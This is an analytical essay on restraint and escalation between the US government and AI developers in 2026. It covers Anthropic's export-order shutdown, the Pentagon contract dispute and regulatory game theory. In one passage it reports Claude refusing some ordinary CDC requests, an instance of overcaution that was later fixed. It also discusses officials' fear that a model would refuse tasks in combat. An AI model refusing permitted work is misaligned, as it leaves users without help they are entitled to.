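# Restraint and escalation between governments and AI developers

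## What governments and AI developers need from each other

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

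The US government regulates AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and also buys from them. These companies build general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude models, that write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, press reports in early June described the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Another part of the government was about to restrict the same model.

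### Restraint, escalation and dual-use technology

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies sell dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Software security is the clearest example. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's code can help the bank's engineers repair it or help a thief break in, and the wording of the request may not reveal which of them is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put heavy safeguards on Fable for general sale and gave the less guarded Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

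Restraint means holding back from using a power one has over the other side, so an agency with no legal authority to stop a release shows no restraint by letting it go ahead. Escalation means moving to a more burdensome or coercive measure than the one before it. Both terms apply to companies as well as governments, and neither settles who is right. The Commerce Department had authority over software exports well before June 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order was therefore an escalation, whether or not the security worry behind it was sound.

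### What the state needs

First, the government needs AI capability. According to The Cairo Review, it wants the best available models inside its own secure systems, on conditions it can shape. It buys these models from private companies and sometimes needs the companies' staff as well. For example, Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations.

A government also needs information. A developer learns what a new model can do months before anyone outside, and an agency that hears of a dangerous ability only at launch has little time to prepare. The promises Anthropic made when the June order ended give a fair idea of what officials lack. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around those models, and to assign its own technical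 staff to work with the testers. It also promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), advance copies of its reports on attackers, and a share of its computing capacity for government research.

Security is harder to satisfy because it involves conflicting aims. Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Defense Department official, describes the White House's strategy after Mythos appeared as a race to repair software before adversaries had comparable tools. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites estimates that put China's leading models three to eight months behind the best American ones. Winning that race means giving the tools to as many defenders as possible, which makes it harder to keep them from attackers. Ferren would accept some leakage for the sake of wide defence,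 but the officials who wrote the June order evidently would not, at least for those two models. Either policy depends on the developer, since only the developer can rework the safeguards. The June dispute ended with a new filter that Anthropic's engineers had trained.

### What the developer needs

Government contracts bring AI developers revenue and some standing. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts, which may be an overstatement. President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models, yet a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, and by November it was seeking a stock market valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors apparently thought the company could do without federal contracts.

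Developers depend on Washington because it influences their access to advanced chips, to electricity and building permits for data centres, and to foreign markets. The prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing describes a dependence on chips from Taiwan and on computing infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Much of the company's infrastructure spending is fixed, while its revenue rises and falls with use, so an order that stopped sales for a few weeks would leave most of its bills in place.

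This is why companies value legal certainty, by which they mean knowing in advance what the government will allow. Anthropic told investors that measures like the June order could recur and could do it "significant reputational harm" however they turned out, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A business that builds its operations on one model now has to allow for the chance that the model will suddenly become unavailable. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) counted possible regulation as a new reason for customers to spread their AI tools over several suppliers. Anthropic also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, a passage that Stanciuc (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political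 backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list many risks in a prospectus as a precaution, so a long list proves little, but these risks had already come about once.

### What each can withhold, and at what price

The government can withhold purchases, permits and export permission, while a developer can withhold its agreement to contract terms, its engineers' time, early access that the law doesn't require and, at the extreme, the product itself.

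Most of these threats hurt the side that carries them out. According to Ferren, the June order unsettled the market for AI security tools when the White House wanted companies to fix their software. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other G7 leaders about relying on American models. The Cairo Review adds that sudden restrictions make Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, look like the safer choice. A developer that refuses the government leaves an opening for competitors who will agree.

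Governments and AI developers depend on each other, but unequally. A government can change the law or enforce an order, while a company can only persuade, refuse or go to court. But the company has knowledge that officials cannot easily replace.

The conflict involves more than two parties. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells Claude through its cloud service and develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Amazon researchers also wrote the report on Fable's safeguards that led to the June order. Anyone who treats such episodes as conflicts between one government and one company will misread them.

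### The measures, from mild to severe

Informal pressure, which American lawyers call jawboning, consists of official requests, warnings or threats without a binding order. An all-lawful-uses clause is a contract term that lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, whatever the seller's own usage rules say. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. An export control requires a company to get permission before sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. To compel a developer to act, the government would most likely use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Pentagon officials threatened Anthropic with that act at a meeting in February 2026, according to people familiar with the meeting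 cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Most of the examples below come from *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), which compares the June order with the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. A stranger example, of lobbying, comes from *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the US government a five percent stake.

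| Measure | What it involves | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: request | Officials ask, with no binding order | Reported requests that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily | Bove |
| Government: public criticism | Officials attack a company by name | Trump adviser David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" | Kahn |
| Government: contract term | An agency makes broad rights of use a condition of purchase | The Pentagon's demand for use "for any lawful purpose" | Kahn |
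| Government: exclusion | An agency drops a supplier and restricts its contractors' use of it | The supply-chain risk designation of March 2026 | Kahn |
| Government: export order | An agency bars access by foreigners without its permission | The order of June 2026 | Kahn |
| Government: compulsion | The state forces a company to supply | The threat of February 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Government: takeover | The state takes control of the company | None; US frontier developers remain in private hands | The Cairo Review |
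| Developer: lobbying | A company tries to shape policy by argument or offer | Altman's five percent idea | Moon |
| Developer: refusal | A company rejects a demand and accepts the consequences | Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's terms | Kahn |
| Developer: lawsuit | A company asks a court to overturn a measure | Anthropic's challenge to the designation | Kahn |
| Developer: withdrawal | A company stops supplying a product to put pressure on the government | No clear case; the June shutdown was compliance | Anthropic |

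The ranking is by legal force, which may not match the actual damage. A request can do more damage than a contract term, because a company that depends on official goodwill may comply and then have no order to challenge in court. Governments also skip steps, as when officials threatened both exclusion and compulsion at the February meeting.

Takeover is the least tested measure. Porcaro (2026) describes how it might happen in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". If a company had 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could seize all of them for $200 million, or 51 percent for $102 million, and either would give it control. Anthropic's planned structure separates control from value far more sharply. A trust would hold one special share, which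 appoints a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders would hold another, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that a government might seize just those two shares and owe far less than the company's market value.

He grants that this would be novel, that a court might be sceptical and that engineers could leave. Losing engineers looks like the largest obstacle, since much of what a government would want from the company is its employees' knowledge. The president might also need approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

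Officials have so far rejected nationalizing AI companies. Trump flatly said no when Time magazine asked him about it, though he said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposed even stakes when an interviewer raised them in September 2026, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The second Trump administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies, however, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

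A government's role can grow without escalation. The Cairo Review expects American control to deepen in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on training and release, then classified development and priority access to hardware. It expects outright nationalization only if those measures fail or a crisis intervenes. A company can accept some of these measures willingly. Anthropic's promises of 30 June, made as part of a truce, gave the government more access than before.

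### Two meanings of regulatory restraint

"Regulatory restraint" can mean either a government's reluctance to use its powers over firms or the rules that restrain how people build and use a technology. Repealing a safety rule increases the first kind of restraint and reduces the second, so it can seem that giving companies more freedom always means less control over the technology.

The government is itself a user of AI. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept a clause allowing all lawful uses of its models, Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government was using its power as a buyer to remove limits on what the military could do with the firm's models. The demand weakened restraint both in how the government treats developers and in how it uses AI.

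The Commerce Department's June order is a more mixed case. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that rejected any licensing of frontier models and offered developers a voluntary 30-day route for government testing before release. Ten days later, the department stopped a released product by letter. Its order strictly limited two models while it lasted, but set no general rule for when a model is safe enough to sell.

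A statute could bind both developers and agencies by fixing the tests a model must pass and the steps an agency must follow to block it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls for such a process, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Michael takes the opposite view, that companies should develop their products and the government should enforce existing laws when something goes wrong. His approach spares firms an approval process but gives them less warning of what officials will do in an emergency. Pressure for emergency action grows once people accept a technology as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, a process scholars call securitization.

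### The starting point, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their models before release. That October President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, test their models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and began deregulating, though the institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By the start of 2026 the government had few binding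 rules for frontier developers and relied increasingly on their products. In Ferren's account, the emergence of Mythos early that year pushed the White House from deregulation towards caution.

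## How cooperation between a regulator and a firm holds or breaks down

The US had few binding rules for frontier AI developers in early 2026, so the government and the companies depended on each other's restraint. Scholars of ordinary regulation have long studied when such restraint lasts. One influential explanation treats an inspector and a factory as players in a repeated game, where they face the same kind of choice many times and what each does now affects how the other behaves next time.

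### Scholz's model of enforcement

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a regulator and a firm that each have two options. The regulator can be lenient, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting cheaper ways of reaching a goal, or strict, enforcing every rule to the letter. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Scholz illustrates this with an air pollution example. Some of its numbers are loosely based on two California cases, one of cooperation and one of costly legal battles, and the rest are hypothetical.

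| | Agency is lenient | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Costs the firm $2 million; cuts pollution by 100 tons | Costs the firm $4 million; cuts pollution by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Costs the firm $1 million; cuts pollution by 50 tons | Costs the firm $3 million; cuts pollution by 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, no matter what the other does. A single encounter is therefore what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which the firm evades and the agency cracks down, although both would prefer compliance and leniency.

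When an agency deals with the same firms repeatedly, it can encourage compliance by playing tit for tat, being lenient with firms that complied last time and strict with firms that evaded. A firm that evades now saves $1 million once but bears the cost of strict enforcement later. Whether that cost deters it depends on how much weight it gives the future, from 0 to 1. Scholz calculates this weight by multiplying the present value of a dollar earned next round by the chance that there will be a next round. In the pollution example, complying is more profitable for any firm whose weight is above 0.5. Scholz puts the average company's weight at about 0.8, so most firms should comply even if they care only about money.

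An agency can still lose cooperation by asking for too much. In another of Scholz's examples, a compliant firm pays $9,400 and the threshold for cooperation is 0.67. If the firm has to pay $150 more, the threshold rises to 0.92, which few firms would meet. If the agency instead lets cooperative firms reach the same goal by methods that cost 10 percent less, the threshold falls to 0.23. These figures are hypothetical, and Scholz left testing to later work, but they suggest that flexibility can improve compliance as much as heavier fines can.

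### A worked illustration

Suppose a government and a developer each get 3 points a round when both show restraint and 1 point when both fight. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose also that any breach ends cooperation for good. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute.

A side that keeps to restraint gets 3 points in every round. A side that breaks it gets 5 points once and 1 point in every round after that. If *w* is the weight on the future, restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and a breach is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when:

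*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from a breach, and the bottom is that gain plus the 2 points lost in each later round because of the breach. If the payoff from exploitation rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. A government or company with a weight of 0.6 would keep to restraint when the payoff is 5 and abandon it when the payoff is 9, even if it had become no more hostile.

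Cooperation is harder to sustain when the stakes are high. The more valuable an AI capability is, the more a government gains by taking it on its own terms, and the more a developer gains by ignoring a request to wait. Urgency also weakens cooperation, because it leads both sides to give less weight to the future. An official who thinks the next six months will decide a contest with a rival state has little reason to protect a supplier's goodwill for the years after that, and a company close to running out of money has little reason to protect an agency's.

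The formula leaves out the possible loss from being exploited because it assumes that each side knows how the other will play. Real officials don't know this. Under tit for tat, a side can be exploited for one round before it retaliates. That is tolerable when the damage is some extra pollution, but if it could be a major cyberattack, an official may prefer to act first.

High stakes also make forgiveness harder. Under tit for tat, a firm can evade, accept one round of punishment and then evade again. By Scholz's formula, preventing that cycle in the illustration requires a weight of 0.67 on future payoffs when the payoff from exploitation is 5. When that payoff is 9, even the most patient player gains more from the cycle than from restraint, so only a longer or harsher punishment would prevent it. At that payoff, the two sides would also do better by taking turns exploiting each other than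 by cooperating, so the game is no longer a standard prisoner's dilemma.

Scholz points out that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to improve, and that a single misunderstanding could put it there. By contrast, the Commerce Department lifted its export order in June 2026, after 18 days, in return for a new filter and a set of promises.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. Scholz treats it as lengthening each round. If a firm's weight on the future is 0.8 over one year, it falls to 0.64 when the agency needs two years to detect what the firm did. Giving government testers early access to new models therefore helps cooperation as well as safety, because it shortens the time in which a company could break a promise unnoticed.

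### Mild measures backed by severe ones

Scholz's agency has only two options. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose a pyramid of escalating steps. In their example, a regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm keeps resisting, the regulator moves on to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. The base is wide because most cases should end there. When a firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

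Persuasion works better when the firm knows what penalties can follow if it fails, but a single severe penalty is not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. The public would rarely accept that for anything less than an extraordinary offence, so the station can safely ignore threats over smaller ones. A range of gradually increasing penalties gives the regulator punishments it could believably use. It also discourages firms from stalling while they bargain for easier terms.

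By this standard, the US government was poorly equipped in 2026. It could make requests or issue drastic orders, but it had no general rule on releasing models and so could not impose a modest fine for breaking one.

The evidence for the pyramid comes partly from Braithwaite's interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers there wanted profits, but many also wanted to obey the law or look after their residents, and the same person could act on either motive. Punishing such people first insulted them and lost their goodwill, while relying on persuasion alone let others cheat. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because staff took them aside and told them where the problems were.

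A survey of 96 Australian regulators gives weaker support. It found a group of agencies that almost never used their enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns". The survey did not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency may leave its powers unused because the industry has won it over. An agency that has never used its strongest power may also lose in court the first time it tries, which would make its later threats less credible.

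### Why unreasonable enforcement breeds resistance

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan studied the harms of strict enforcement in *Going by the Book* (1982). In a passage Scholz quotes, they describe an inspector who walks through a factory enforcing every rule. The inspector may miss more serious dangers that the rules don't cover, and alienates the managers, who then stop cooperating. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, Bardach and Kagan found that such resentment can spread from single firms to a whole industry, with companies teaching each other how to fight regulators in court. Firms look for loopholes, and officials write ever more detailed rules to close them.

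Bardach and Kagan's interviews also give reasons to distrust leniency. Many workplace safety inspectors remembered at least one firm that had taken advantage of relaxed inspections to hide violations. Bardach and Kagan objected to unreasonable enforcement, such as insisting on an expensive remedy for a trivial risk, and a strict agency can avoid that. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental law, still favours a system based on deterrence, with more help for firms that are trying to comply and more flexible enforcement.

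Whether a firm accepts punishment may depend on whether it thinks the rule is right. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy's success depends on how well regulators can align the law and the moral views of the people they regulate. If so, penalties should work better on an AI company that has been careless than on one that refuses a demand on ethical grounds.

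Scholz, and Ayres and Braithwaite, also rely on a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the government punished the 5 percent. Coglianese's *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* (2024) argues that improving compliance takes more than pursuing a few bad firms. It cites an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that perhaps 75 percent of major US polluters break their environmental requirements each year. Weak enforcement might explain that, but so might rules too numerous and complex to follow. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, the percentages matter less than how the other developers interpret the punishment of one. They may see it as a warning against misconduct or as a sign that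 good conduct will not protect them.

### Does firmness provoke, or does leniency invite?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways states misjudge each other. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | One side punishes the other and expects better behaviour | One side makes concessions and expects better behaviour |
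| The response | The other side becomes frightened or angry and hardens its position | The other side infers weakness and demands more |
| The outcome | Both escalate until a minor difference becomes a major conflict | The conceding side finally stands firm, but the other doesn't believe it |
| The advice | Conciliate | Stand firm |

The same events can fit both models. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier and the company sued, which looks like a spiral. But an official could argue that granting the exceptions Anthropic wanted would have led other suppliers to demand their own.

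Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, concluded that Cold War supporters of conciliation and supporters of deterrence disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, not about values or general theories of international relations. Governments and AI developers also have to judge whether the other side would stop if it got what it says it wants. The MIT handout suggests that firmness is safest against an opponent that has larger aims than it admits and knows that it does. Concessions are riskier when the opponent is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when what it gains would help it take more. Winning one contract clause may give a government little power to win the next, but control over a company's chips or releases would give it a great deal.

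To tell whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits, a researcher would need a record of each side's demands before the first coercive step, to see whether they grew after punishment or after concessions. Internal documents might show whether officials and executives acted out of fear or because they thought the other side was weak. The best test is how one side responds when the other backs down. The spiral model predicts a softer response, and the deterrence model predicts new demands.

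Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as a conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour produces more from the other. A lawsuit that follows a penalty is little evidence of a spiral, since a company may sue simply to recover lost business. To establish a spiral, a researcher would have to show that the lawsuit led officials to take a further measure they would not otherwise have taken.

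Even good records may not show what the other side intends. Jervis (1988) warns in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even decades later, citing Britain's reading of Germany before 1914. People also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. An official who thinks a company is hostile may treat its lawsuit as proof and its offer of help as a trick, and the company's executives may misread the official in the same way.

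### How well the theory fits AI

Scholz's model treats the regulator as a single agency, but governments have many, with different interests. An intelligence agency that relies on an AI model would suffer if the government banned it, while a department that controls exports might lose nothing. One can hold back while the other escalates, so a company may be unable to tell whether its restraint has made any difference. Tit for tat depends on the other side recognising the pattern, and agencies acting separately can hide it. Scholz also notes that when officials win enough political support for being strict whatever a firm does, they will be strict with everyone, and the firm loses its reason to cooperate.

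Competition between firms makes conflict less harmful to the government, which can turn to another supplier. In the illustration, if the government's payoff from conflict rises from 1 to 2, its threshold for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Competition also weakens firms' resistance. Scholz shows that firms facing a bullying agency would do better if they all refused to comply, but each does better by complying while the others refuse. An AI company that sees a rival lose a government contract may dislike the precedent and still bid for the work.

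Officials put less weight on the future because they may leave office. An official who values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and has an even chance of still being in the job, gives that payoff a weight of 0.45, which is too low for restraint even in the milder version of the illustration. Institutions could solve this if successors kept their predecessors' promises, but Trump quickly revoked Biden's AI order. By Scholz's reasoning, a company that expects such a reversal will cooperate less before it happens.

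The stakes of the repeated game between a regulator and an AI developer also change from round to round. A factory inspection this year is much like last year's, but each generation of AI models may bring new dangers and new military uses. Restraint over earlier models is therefore a poor guide to how either side will treat a much more capable one.

Scholz takes the law as given and leaves lobbying out, but governments and AI developers are also fighting over what the law should be. A statute could support restraint by penalising companies that hide dangerous results and by giving companies a quick appeal against officials who overstep. Both measures would reduce what each side gains by exploiting the other's cooperation. A statute could also give officials so much power that they no longer needed a developer's cooperation. Even before a statute passed, a company that expected a strict rule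 would have a reason to release its model early.

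## Contract terms and exclusion: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the US Defense Department worked together for more than a year before they clashed over how the military could use Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies began using the model in 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 the department had declared the company a risk to national security. The fullest public account of what happened in between is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

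The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than Anthropic's commercial one. The policy allowed it to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Officials did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

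### What an all-lawful-uses clause changes

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

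A clause allowing any lawful use prevents the seller from claiming a breach when the government uses the product in a way that is legal but violates the usage policy. The law is then the only limit. In military matters, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and a court may never hear the question if the operation is secret.

However, a version of Claude trained to refuse a task would still refuse it after Anthropic had signed the clause. Officials who feared refusals in combat therefore needed more than Anthropic's agreement, and both courts later had to deal with the difference between what the contract allowed and what Claude was trained to do.

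Hegseth's memorandum covered every AI contract, so any rival that wanted the Pentagon's business had to accept the clause or negotiate its own exception. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Amodei was an angry competitor, so his memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

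Hegseth's remark about other vendors also weakens the argument that an exception for Anthropic would have led them to demand their own. If no other vendor shared Anthropic's concerns, that risk was small, at least in the short run.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The tone was respectful. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help move the department to another supplier.

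Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and repeated the case in a New York Times interview. Hegseth said that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

A military operation added to the distrust. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

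At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

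At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if they were unhelpful during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity.

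Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on 28 February and the Treasury on 2 March.

The department prepared the legal paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two laws on 4 March. In an email to Amodei that morning about the latest draft contract, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

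The email is hard to reconcile with the designation. The same official described Anthropic as a hostile party in a risk assessment and, two days later, as a partner close to a deal. Because both descriptions came from one person, it is more likely that the department saw the designation at least partly as leverage than that different offices wanted different things, the usual reason for a government's mixed signals. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have settled quietly once they had punished the company in public.

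The department also skipped milder measures. It could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the department went from persuasion almost directly to the top.

The emails do not show whether firmness provoked Anthropic or whether leniency would have encouraged it. The deterrence model predicts that concessions bring new demands, but the Pentagon had asked for the removal of every restriction from the start, so it had nothing to add when Anthropic gave up most of them. Anthropic did not expand its two limits either, and both were in its usage policy before the dispute.

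### The Pentagon's case

American voters elect the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may fight. Trump wrote that this decision belongs to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei is not accountable to voters. If a supplier can forbid a type of surveillance or weapon that Congress has allowed, a private company holds part of a public power. This objection applies even if the supplier has good intentions, since the next supplier may have worse ones.

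A commander also has to know what equipment will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles may not have time for a call, though Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility. Michael's assessment described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of hidden biases that the department could not detect. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and nobody can list in advance every request this training will affect.

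Neither of the two incidents the department could point to is strong evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The other incident was the executive's question about the military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation, and Michael identified no step that the company had taken to stop it.

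Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March but dropped it from his next declaration a week later. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

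A narrower worry remained that Anthropic might train its views into a future version in ways that testing would miss. This is a reasonable worry about every developer, because AI models are hard to inspect, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Anthropic differed from other developers in that officials no longer trusted it.

### Anthropic's case

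Anthropic did not object to all military work. Its policy allowed offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState, weapons development. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because of reliability. Based on its own training and testing, Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet operate them dependably, and it feared that Claude would act when it shouldn't and kill the wrong people. The Pentagon also worried about reliability, but it feared that Claude would fail to act when needed.

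Amodei also told Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. If so, a promise to obey the law offers little protection. Officials can answer that Congress should fill any gap. The Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger on surveillance than on weapons, because how much a state may watch its citizens is a political decision. On weapons, the developer knows more than a general about how often its model makes mistakes.

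Anthropic also made an argument that did not depend on being right about either use. Amodei accepted that the department "makes military decisions", and said the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology case by case. Anthropic claimed only a seller's freedom to decline terms. The department could then buy elsewhere, as Lin repeatedly said. Anthropic challenged the penalty for declining, which went beyond the lost contract and affected its other customers and its reputation.

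The Pentagon replied that Claude also reached the department inside other contractors' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded suppliers. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and that exemption might cover some uses of Claude, so the department's concern had some basis. Michael's assessment had not mentioned that concern.

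### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth made the two designations under separate statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military networks. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March in separate courts, because the 2018 act sends cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

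| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
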